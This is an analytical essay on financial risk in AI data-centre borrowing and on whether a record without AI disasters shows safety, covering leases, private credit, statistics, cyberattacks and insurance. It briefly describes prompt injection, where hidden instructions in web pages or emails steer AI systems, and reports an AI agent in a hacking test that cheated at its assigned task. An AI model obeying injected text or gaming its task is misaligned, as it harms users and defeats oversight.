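We can look for disaster myopia in the AI boom while it is still under way. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI. Their current plans would cost more than $10 trillion if all were carried out, according to Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Boom May Be Sowing Seeds of Another Financial Crisis* (2026). Central banks in Europe and the United States warned about this borrowing in November 2026. Later that month, the economist Jason Furman argued that the widespread nervousness was reassuring.

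### How companies pay for data centres

The largest builders, cloud computing and internet companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle (often called hyperscalers), used to pay mostly out of their own cash. Furman (2026), in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders*, reports that capital spending by the five biggest AI spenders used about half of the cash their businesses generated in 2024, and 95 percent over the latest four quarters. Borrowing paid for about 9 percent of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. As a group, these companies could just about have paid for everything in cash, but they borrowed anyway, presumably because they had other uses for cash and because some invested far more than they earned while others invested less.

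Much of the new debt consists of ordinary bonds. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, as summarised in *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (Fan, 2026). Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds (which rating agencies consider fairly safe) from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023.

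Companies also borrow from private credit funds, which lend investors' money directly, and they often do so through a separate company. Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026) describes one example, Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, which belongs to a joint venture. The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80 percent of the venture, so the full debt does not appear on Meta's balance sheet. Meta recorded only a $2.37 billion investment, according to *“消失”的万亿债务* (2026), an article on the Chinese business website Huxiu.

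Lenders to such a venture rely on the tenant's promise to pay rent. Under US accounting rules, a company does not record a lease as a liability until it starts using the building, so leases on unfinished data centres do not count as debt. "Take-or-pay" contracts, which oblige a company to pay for a supply even if it doesn't use it, do not count as debt either.

Some companies also guarantee the future value of equipment. Suppose a developer borrows to buy $100 of chips, and the chipmaker guarantees that they will be worth $40 after three years. If they then sell for only $15, the chipmaker pays the $25 difference. Chip prices would probably fall that far only if demand for AI were weak, when the chipmaker's own sales would be falling too.

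Suppliers also fund their customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come from outside the two companies. This "circular financing" resembles Minsky's account of a boom, in which each firm's profits depend on other firms' investment, but here the firms are all in one industry.

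### The official warnings

The European Central Bank (ECB) estimated that eight companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic, had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in mid-2026. The ECB wrote that the rapid shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles", as Lichtenberg reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (2026). The Federal Reserve used a different method and counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies. Lichtenberg reports that those commitments have grown faster than the companies' debt. Seven technology companies had just over $800 billion of recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), so the commitments are almost four times as large.

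A commitment differs from a debt because the company gets the use of a data centre in return, and the payments may be spread over many years. But the company still has to pay if AI earns less than the company hoped. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that complex financing could make it harder for investors to identify who bears the losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

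*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga, 2026) is the ECB's detailed comparison with 2008. Puga and five colleagues point to hidden obligations, circular revenue, credit ratings that bond investors may not believe, and leverage building up outside banks. They also worry that some loans will outlast the assets they paid for. If a company repays a $100 loan evenly over eight years but its chips earn money for only five, it still owes $37.50 when the income stops.

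That last problem is the reverse of the one in 2008, when banks funded long-term mortgages with overnight loans. A loan that outlasts the chips can bankrupt the borrower, but the lenders can't demand their money back the next morning.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) became more worried during 2026. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (BIS, 2026) said that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". By October, *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026) described a rising share of investment that relied on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements.

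BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* compared AI with the canals of the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. Each was a real breakthrough that attracted more money than its returns could justify, and each boom ended in a recession. So a technology's usefulness does not protect the people who finance it from losses. But these examples are all famous busts, so we can't use them to estimate how often an investment boom ends well.

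The BIS also suggests that companies might invest too much even if nobody is complacent, because each may believe that only a few firms will dominate the market. Suppose four firms each spend $19 billion competing for a market worth $100 billion. Together they spend $76 billion and make a profit of $24 billion. If the market is worth only $50 billion, they lose $26 billion. Each firm may have understood this risk and still preferred it to dropping out.

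The BIS does write of "growing investor complacency", but it is referring to shares. It found that the extra return on the largest US shares, relative to their volatility, had fallen since the pandemic. Muir's work on credit booms showed that a smaller reward for risk can also mean that investors mind risk less.

The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee also discussed the danger, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The minutes also show that some policymakers had suggested raising interest rates by half a percentage point in December, which would make new borrowing more expensive.

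### Furman's case for calm

Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, accepts that AI investors may lose a lot of money, but he argues that financial crises come from assets that people wrongly believe are safe. In 2006 many people worried about house prices, but few worried about the top-rated securities made from mortgages, which banks used as collateral for overnight loans. He thinks that without those securities, the fall in house prices would have badly hurt homebuilding but would not have caused a financial crisis.

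He sees no such false safety in the weakest parts of the AI boom. CoreWeave, which borrows to buy Nvidia chips and rents them out, issued bonds at 9.6 percent interest that now yield about 15 percent. Insuring its debt against default costs about 12 percent of the insured amount a year. Insuring the debt of Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, costs about 3 percent, roughly four times as much as a year earlier.

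The formula for a fair premium converts these prices into rough probabilities. If creditors would lose 60 percent of their money in a default, a 12 percent premium implies a 20 percent chance of default each year, and a 3 percent premium implies a 5 percent chance. Sellers of insurance usually charge more than the fair premium, so they probably think defaults are somewhat less likely than this. Still, lenders with disaster myopia would charge far less.

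Losses should also spread less easily than in 2008. The listed and semi-private funds that make many private credit loans have about $1 of debt for every $1 of equity, a leverage ratio of 2, so they could lose half their assets before becoming insolvent. Firms that held risky mortgage assets in 2007 had leverage ratios of 30 to 40 or more, so a loss of about 3 percent could make them insolvent.

According to the BIS, direct lending funds, the main kind of private credit fund, have about 15 percent of their portfolios in AI and information technology. If a fund with assets worth twice its equity lost half of what it had lent to those sectors, it would lose 7.5 percent of its assets and 15 percent of its equity. The fund's investors would bear that loss, and the banks that had lent to it would lose nothing.

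Furman adds that households are stronger, with debt at 66 percent of GDP compared with about 98 percent at the 2008 peak, and that the memory of the crisis has changed behaviour. The hyperscalers have also cut share buybacks, whereas large US banks were still buying back their shares before 2008. Huxiu calculates that five hyperscalers spent $48 billion on buybacks in the last quarter of 2021 and $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

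His argument has a gap, though, because today's prices don't show how nervous lenders were when they lent. The first buyers of CoreWeave's bonds accepted 9.6 percent. At today's yield of 15 percent, those bonds are worth about $82 per $100 of face value if they have five years left. Only a year ago, when borrowing was already growing fast, Oracle's creditors paid a quarter of today's price to insure against default. Lenders may have been complacent for much of the boom and become careful late in it.

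### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi borrowers

Minsky sorted borrowers into three kinds by whether their income covers all payments due, only the interest, or not even the interest. The available figures are only enough to classify AI borrowers roughly.

| Borrower | Likely type | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The largest cloud companies | Hedge | How soon their off-balance-sheet payments fall due |
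| Oracle | Probably speculative | Whether OpenAI can pay for the data centres |
| Ventures such as Hyperion | Hedge while the tenant stays | Whether the tenant can leave before the venture repays its debt |
| CoreWeave and similar firms | Speculative, and at risk of becoming Ponzi | The interest rate on new loans, and how long chips keep their value |
| AI developers | Ponzi if new funding has to pay their bills | How fast revenue grows |

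The largest companies look safe even if we count their commitments as debts, as Minsky's definitions require. Spread evenly over 15 years, $4 trillion in commitments comes to about $270 billion a year. According to the BIS, the five largest hyperscalers will spend more than $1 trillion on AI from 2025 through 2026, or over $500 billion a year, so they could meet payments of that size by cutting new investment roughly in half. The comparison is crude because the two figures cover different companies and many payments will come sooner.

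But the companies best able to survive a bust could make it worse by cutting investment to protect themselves, which would hurt everyone who depends on that spending. The BIS notes that the contractors who build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets. Chipmakers would lose sales and might have to pay out on their guarantees at the same time.

CoreWeave's position depends heavily on interest rates. Suppose a firm like it earns $12 a year (an invented figure), after running costs, for every $100 of debt. At 9.6 percent, it can pay the interest and $2.40 of principal, so it is a speculative borrower. If it had to refinance everything at 15 percent, it would be $3 short of the interest and would become a Ponzi borrower. Nervous lending may keep losses from spreading, but it may also start the defaults by raising the rates that borrowers pay.

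AI developers fit Minsky's categories least well. A company that pays for computing with money from new investors resembles a Ponzi borrower, but shareholders cannot demand interest or repayment. If the funding stops, the first creditors to suffer may be those who lent to the company's suppliers.

### Where lenders still look relaxed

By Furman's own test, we should worry about assets that investors believe are safe, but his best examples of nervousness involve borrowers that everyone knows are risky. Lenders seem much calmer elsewhere. The Federal Reserve found that the extra interest on corporate bonds was still below its long-run median. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns of elevated financial stability risks amid geoeconomic shock* (2026) reports that in May the ECB described these premiums as compressed around the world and said that markets seemed to underestimate several risks.

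Private credit funds also charge AI and technology companies about the same as other borrowers, and lend to them for similar periods, even though the loans tend to be larger. The BIS questions whether the funds are pricing the risk properly. Huxiu reports that interest rates on loans secured by AI chips have fallen from 15 to 5.9 percent. Stronger borrowers and chipmakers' guarantees may explain some of that fall, but guarantees are least reliable in an industry-wide slump.

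The market in securities backed by data-centre rents, which had grown from $1.3 billion in 2022 to $40 billion, also deserves watching, as do Hyperion's A+ rated bonds. The bonds paid 6.58 percent, about 2¼ points more than US government bonds by Furman's figures, so buyers did not treat them as riskless. The closest parallel with 2008 would be a bank or fund using such securities as collateral for large overnight loans, but Furman sees little of that so far.

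Banks are more involved than the low leverage of private credit funds suggests. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies and funds tied to advanced computing, according to the Federal Reserve's November figures, reported by EconoTimes. A 10 percent loss on this would be about $100 billion, somewhat less than Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch together had lost on mortgages by June 2008. Much of the exposure is to very profitable technology companies, so a loss that large would require a severe bust.

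European banks have little direct exposure but strong links with other financial firms that could suffer, according to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). The ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit and found limited direct losses for euro area financial institutions. Insurers and pension funds could lose more if the shock spread to shares and risky bonds (Financial Times, *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*).

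Some private credit funds are already facing something like a slow run. The BIS reports that retail investors have asked for their money back, and some funds have sold assets to repay them although their contracts didn't require it. Other funds have limited withdrawals, which makes a sudden collapse less likely. But funds that are paying out withdrawals cannot easily refinance AI borrowers.

Historical warning signs are mixed. Greenwood and colleagues' "red zone" requires both share prices and business debt relative to GDP to grow unusually fast. US business debt has been falling relative to GDP, according to the Federal Reserve, although it remains high by historical standards. Household debt has been falling too. The United States therefore has an AI borrowing boom without a general credit boom. But the business debt figure leaves out the $3 trillion of commitments, which equal roughly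 a tenth of US GDP and will partly become recorded debt as data centres open.

### Do widespread warnings disprove complacency?

The financial world has been thinking about the dangers of the AI boom. Twice a year the Federal Reserve asks its market contacts to name the main risks to financial stability. In November 2025, 30 percent mentioned AI, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). Zhao's *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (2026) reports that the share rose to 50 percent in May 2026 and 87 percent in November.

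However, people also gave plenty of warnings before earlier crashes. Lending continued after warnings from a US Senate subcommittee in 1977, Borio and White in 2003 and Rajan in 2005. It also continued after Alan Greenspan asked about "irrational exuberance" in share prices in December 1996, more than three years before technology shares peaked.

Warnings about AI have not stopped lending either. investingLive's *ECB sounds warning on "bubble" in AI stocks* (2024) reports that the ECB was concerned about an AI bubble in November 2024. Most of the growth in AI debt came afterwards. Naming AI as a risk in a survey does not require giving up income, as turning down a loan does. Goetzmann and colleagues also found that investors report a high chance of a crash even in ordinary times, so worry expressed in surveys is a poor guide to what lenders will do.

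Furman's distinction between house prices and mortgage securities explains how widespread worry and complacency can exist together. In 2006 many people rightly feared a fall in house prices but misjudged which assets it would ruin. The AI warnings of November 2026 are better because they specifically cover leases, guarantees and private credit as well as share prices. But they come mainly from central banks, and what lenders charge is a clearer sign of their own views. CoreWeave's lenders now charge a great deal for the risk, but buyers of ordinary corporate bonds still charge less than usual, and AI borrowers are issuing nearly a third of new investment-grade debt outside finance.

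## Do years without a major AI disaster show that AI is safe?

Lenders could lose large sums on AI even if the technology never hurt anyone. A separate worry is that AI systems could cause a major disaster, and that people have grown careless because this hasn't happened yet. Here, a major AI disaster means an event caused by AI systems with deaths or losses on a national scale, although writers on the subject set different thresholds.

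### How a clean record might lead to disaster

The argument resembles Guttentag and Herring's account of banks:

1. Each year without a disaster lowers people's estimate of the danger.
2. Companies that still pay for precautions lose business to rivals that don't.
3. Companies drop precautions that seem unnecessary.
4. People trust AI systems with more important work, so a failure would do more damage.

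The security researcher Johann Rehberger has made most of this argument, as Willison (2025) reports in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. One of Rehberger's main concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will read. AI models do not reliably ignore such instructions, yet companies increasingly let the models take important actions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and companies relax their checks or skip human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking a lack of successful attacks for good security. Simon Willison, a programmer who has long warned about prompt injection, wonders whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm.

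The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Seals in the shuttle's booster rockets had been damaged on earlier flights, but because those shuttles had all come back safely, managers came to see the damage as acceptable. NASA's managers saw signs of danger repeatedly and got used to them, whereas bankers with disaster myopia stop thinking about a danger because they see no sign of it.

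The step about competition is inferred from banking, where careless lenders can undercut careful ones. Suppose each new AI model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and $20 million of extra testing would remove that risk. The testing is clearly worthwhile, because it prevents an average loss of $50 million per model. But a company that skips it on ten models saves $200 million and has a 95 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The temptation to skip testing is stronger if most of the damage would fall on other people.

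Some people who worry about AI hope for a "warning shot", a serious but limited accident that would frighten governments and companies into acting. They assume, as Guttentag and Herring do, that a shock restores caution. But fear can also make governments speed up, as the United States did with its space programme after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. A frightening demonstration of AI's power might likewise persuade governments to build more AI more quickly.

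### What ten quiet years can rule out

Suppose the chance of a major AI disaster is the same every year. By the usual statistical convention, we can reject a level of risk if it would have made the record we have seen less than 5 percent likely. After *n* quiet years, the highest risk we cannot reject is:

highest yearly risk = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Quiet years | Highest yearly risk we cannot reject |
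|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 75 | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly four years ago. Counting from 2016 instead gives ten years without a major AI disaster, but even that cannot rule out a yearly risk of 26 percent.

That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. The record is strong evidence against very high risks. Anyone who thought in 2016 that AI had a one-in-four chance of causing a major disaster each year should have changed their mind by now. But, as with bank shocks, ten quiet years barely help us distinguish an annual risk of 4 percent from one of 1 percent. The difference matters because a 4 percent annual risk means a one-in-three chance of a disaster within a decade.

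### A record set by weaker systems

This calculation works only if the risk stays the same, and AI systems have changed quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, based on how long a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Most of the past decade without a major AI disaster therefore involved systems that could do very little on their own.

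In one hypothetical world, the yearly risk of a major AI disaster is always 1 percent, while in another it starts at 0.01 percent and doubles every year.

| | Constant risk | Doubling risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first year | 1% | 0.01% |
| Risk in the tenth year | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of ten quiet years | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a disaster in the three years after that | 3% | 58% |

Ten years without a disaster are equally likely in both worlds, so someone who knew only that no disaster had happened could not tell which world they were in. They would need evidence about the systems themselves.

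Nobody has shown that danger doubles when the time horizon does. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and models are weaker at work that needs judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

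Ramez Naam's comparison is a good reason not to treat the time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary office. It is a much weaker reason to trust the old safety record, because OpenAI's internal figure was also rising, though more slowly than the forecasts. Progress may also have sped up. METR estimated in early November that capabilities at Anthropic, another leading developer, were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

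There is direct evidence that some risks have changed. In December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a "major step change" in AI's ability to attack computer systems in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). If an organisation has gone ten years without a serious breach, most of that record comes from facing human attackers.

### Estimating a loss that has never happened

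*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem". It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has thought of. An analyst who relies on past losses counts only the first group.

Suppose AI causes 20 accidents a year that cost $50 million each, or $1 billion in total. Suppose each year also has a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster that people have imagined but never seen, which adds an average of $5 billion a year. An estimate based on past losses will usually miss five-sixths of the expected cost, yet it will look accurate in 99 years out of 100.

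Daniel Carpenter and colleagues propose a method for AI that has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, in a scenario that specifies the street corner and the wind direction. For AI, one team would write equally detailed scenarios, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. Repeating the exercise would gradually reduce the number of dangers that nobody has thought of.

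The underwriters would still be guessing at probabilities. People who read about a vivid danger also tend to exaggerate it, as the surveys about stock market crashes suggest. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the two teams independent and expect the exercise to restrain excessive pessimism as well as complacency. A frightening scenario may look much less likely once somebody has to spell out every step.

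### Is the record still clean?

Some people would count several events in 2026 as AI disasters, or at least as near misses. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests that summer. Experts disagreed about what this meant. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the computer scientist Alan Woodward says that the AI agent in the best-known case had cheated at the task it was given, not "gone rogue". The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the real problem was poor security, and that talk of runaway models shifts the blame from companies to their products.

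In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. In late September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen to match. By November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without pause. One of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

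A record showing little trouble was out of date after about two months. However, the NCSC also found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. People chose the targets and launched the attacks, so AI was more a tool than a cause in these cases.

In November, a series of outages stopped flights across the United States for hours, cut people off from Microsoft's email for days, and disrupted Apple's services, several large banks and the National Security Agency's internal network. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) lists these outages, but its headline goes further than the evidence. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that officials said the outages were not a coordinated attack, and that the director of national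 intelligence saw no indication that they were related.

The best-supported explanation for the outages involves AI only indirectly. AI tools now find software flaws so quickly that Microsoft dealt with more than 1,200 in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Companies then rush to install the fixes, or patches, sometimes without full testing, and a bad patch can bring down the systems that depend on it. Senator Mark Warner's office linked botched patches to the outages at the banks and the National Security Agency (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Bank of America's chief executive gave much the same explanation for the banks' problems (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Hurried patching was a likely but unconfirmed cause of the other outages.

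These failures are a poor example of complacency, because the companies skipped tests out of fear. Attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4 percent, of the about 100,000 software flaws that became public in 2026, but nobody could be sure in advance which ones they would use. Emily Forlini quotes one security expert who compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but much better than letting it collapse. Complacency may have come earlier. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, complained that organisations had tolerated weaknesses in their systems "for far too long". Many had presumably escaped harm because human attackers seldom found those weaknesses, and the danger grew when AI made them easy to find.

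Since 2024, several families have sued AI companies, including OpenAI, alleging that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide. Causation will be hard to prove in individual cases, because someone who confides in a chatbot during a crisis might have come to harm without it.

Even if the families prove all their claims, the harms would resemble a bank's ordinary losses more than a shock, because they happen one at a time, to people in different places. A thousand separate deaths are as serious as a thousand deaths in one accident, but we can't draw the same conclusions from them about the chance of a sudden catastrophe.

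People who disagree about whether the record is clean often agree about what happened but define a disaster differently. Some require AI to have acted alone, while others think it is enough that a person used it or that people reacted badly to it. They also disagree about whether to add up many small harms. By the definition used here, none of these events clearly qualifies as a major AI disaster, though the November outages come closest because they affected the whole country. If a definition excluded every case in which people made mistakes, the record would stay clean almost regardless of what happened.

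Near misses may be more useful than arguments over that definition:

yearly risk of disaster ≈ near misses per year × chance that each becomes a disaster

If there are 100 near misses a year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, the yearly risk is about 10 percent. If the number of near misses doubles, the risk roughly doubles too, even if no disaster has happened yet. Nobody knows how likely an AI near miss is to become a disaster, and better reporting can make near misses seem more common. Still, we should give more weight to a rising number of near misses than to the absence of disasters.

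### The case for trusting the record

The best-known argument against treating AI as a special danger is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). The two computer scientists compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but nobody treats as a separate species. Their claim combines a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI.

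Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* emphasise how long a new technology takes to have its full effect. They distinguish the invention of a method, such as a large language model, from the products companies build with it and the spread of those products, and they describe a big gap between models and products. People start with simple uses and only later adapt their habits and organisations to what the technology can do. If this is right, a jump in METR's time horizon does not produce an equal jump in danger, because the new ability takes years to reach power stations and hospitals. In that time, people can find and fix many faults while the damage is still small.

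Driverless cars fit this view well and are a counterexample to the claim that competition punishes caution. Uber sold its self-driving business less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, after a serious accident the year before. Waymo, which had expanded more slowly, became the market leader. But car accidents are frequent and visible enough for customers and regulators to notice which company is careless. A company that neglects a once-in-25-years danger can look as safe as its rivals for a long time.

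A safety record is also much stronger evidence if we can count uses instead of years. Human drivers in the United States cause about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars covered 250 million miles without a death, we could be 95 percent confident that their death rate was lower than that of human drivers, and a large fleet can cover that distance fairly quickly. By this reasoning, billions of uneventful conversations with chatbots are strong evidence that an ordinary conversation is safe.

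The calculation depends on each use being an independent test. But copies of the same model may all share a hidden flaw that appears only in unusual conditions, so billions of conversations could take place without revealing it. Analysts of pooled mortgages made a similar mistake when they treated defaults as largely unrelated.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI normal. The objection is fair, though limited. A record without major disasters supports Narayanan and Kapoor's description of present-day AI better than their prediction about systems that do not exist yet. The reply still allows that their policy advice may be right, for nearly the opposite reason, because if AI is abnormally powerful, slowing down defenders while attackers speed up would be especially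 dangerous.

The autumn's cyberattacks provide evidence for both sides. Attackers adopted AI within months. They do not need a committee's approval or a year of staff training, so the slow spread of technology through organisations protects us less from them. But ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the attacks, as we would expect if AI were a normal technology.

Critics can also object that the analogy, like Guttentag and Herring's theory of banking, is hard to refute, because its supporters can take either a disaster or the lack of one as a sign of complacency.

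The arithmetic of short records still holds despite this criticism, because it only limits what we can conclude. It also doesn't imply that calm is dangerous. Taken alone, a quiet year should lower our estimate of the risk, if only slightly. Anyone who thinks the danger has grown during the calm has to point to something else that changed, such as weaker testing or wider use.

Researchers could measure those changes by recording how long companies test each model before release, or what share of an AI agent's actions a person approves. If the analogy holds, both will fall while nothing goes wrong, and fall less at companies that have had a bad accident. If precautions stay the same or improve through a long period without a disaster, the analogy is wrong, whether or not one follows. Until someone collects such figures, Rehberger's claim that companies are skipping human oversight is plausible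 but hard to assess.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

Disaster myopia in the strict sense grows with the time since the last shock. There has been no AI catastrophe, so it cannot explain why someone would underestimate the danger from AI. A closer parallel is Boz and Mendoza's model of the mortgage boom, in which households sensibly become more confident in a new kind of credit because they have never seen it fail. People who work on AI have no equivalent of the 1930s defaults that bankers can study, so they have to learn from near misses, other technologies and imagined scenarios.

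Public warnings about AI are another difference. The threshold heuristic requires people to stop thinking about a danger, which is unlikely while AI is constantly in the news. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Horne warned in early November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. With so many warnings, the public may well overestimate the danger, as investors do when surveyed about a crash. But bankers also heard plenty of warnings before 1982 and 2008, and kept lending.

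The hardest difference to work around is that the risk of an AI disaster has no market price. A loan's interest rate gives some idea of how risky lenders think it is, and researchers can compare that rate with later losses. The interest rate on an AI company's debt depends on whether the company can repay it, and its share price depends on its future profits, so neither includes the full cost of harm to other people. We therefore can't repeat Baron and Xiong's test of bank shares for AI disasters to see whether society underprices the risk.

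### How insurers treat AI losses

Insurance premiums are the nearest thing to a price for AI risk, but most insurers have not set one. Their ordinary business policies used to cover losses involving AI because the wording did not exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this with the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when insurers found they were paying for hacking losses they had never priced. They responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies.

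The same process has begun for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes what they cover. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third applies to a company's products and finished work. More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but as of July nobody knew how widely insurers would use them.

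*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers did not address AI in their policies and that the market had no clear standard. Some British insurers have started to cover AI explicitly, while American ones concentrate on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, says that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it, and that most companies have not bought separate cover (Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, 2026). Kenneally has a commercial interest, but the other reports describe a similar market.

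Many insurers want to stop covering AI even though they have seen few claims. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke in October of "very limited claim activity to date". An insurer with disaster myopia would respond to so few claims by offering cheap cover.

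They are especially worried about many claims arriving at once. Alan Lyons gives the example of a faulty AI vision system that approves an entire production run of defective goods, leading to thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $200,000 AI loss. If the losses are unrelated, it can expect about 100 claims a year, or $20 million. If they all depend on one widely used model, it will usually pay nothing, but in one year out of 100 it will owe $2 billion. The average yearly loss is $20 million in both cases, so the fair premium is $2,000 per policy in both. But in the second case the insurer needs about $2 billion to survive a bad year.

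An insurer whose policies don't mention AI may be charging nothing for this risk, which is the closest parallel in insurance to lenders who neglect a shock. If the insurer excludes AI, the customer bears the loss and may not realise it. An exclusion is also weak evidence of how large the insurer thinks the risk is, since insurers refuse to cover some risks because they expect heavy losses and others because they don't know what to charge.
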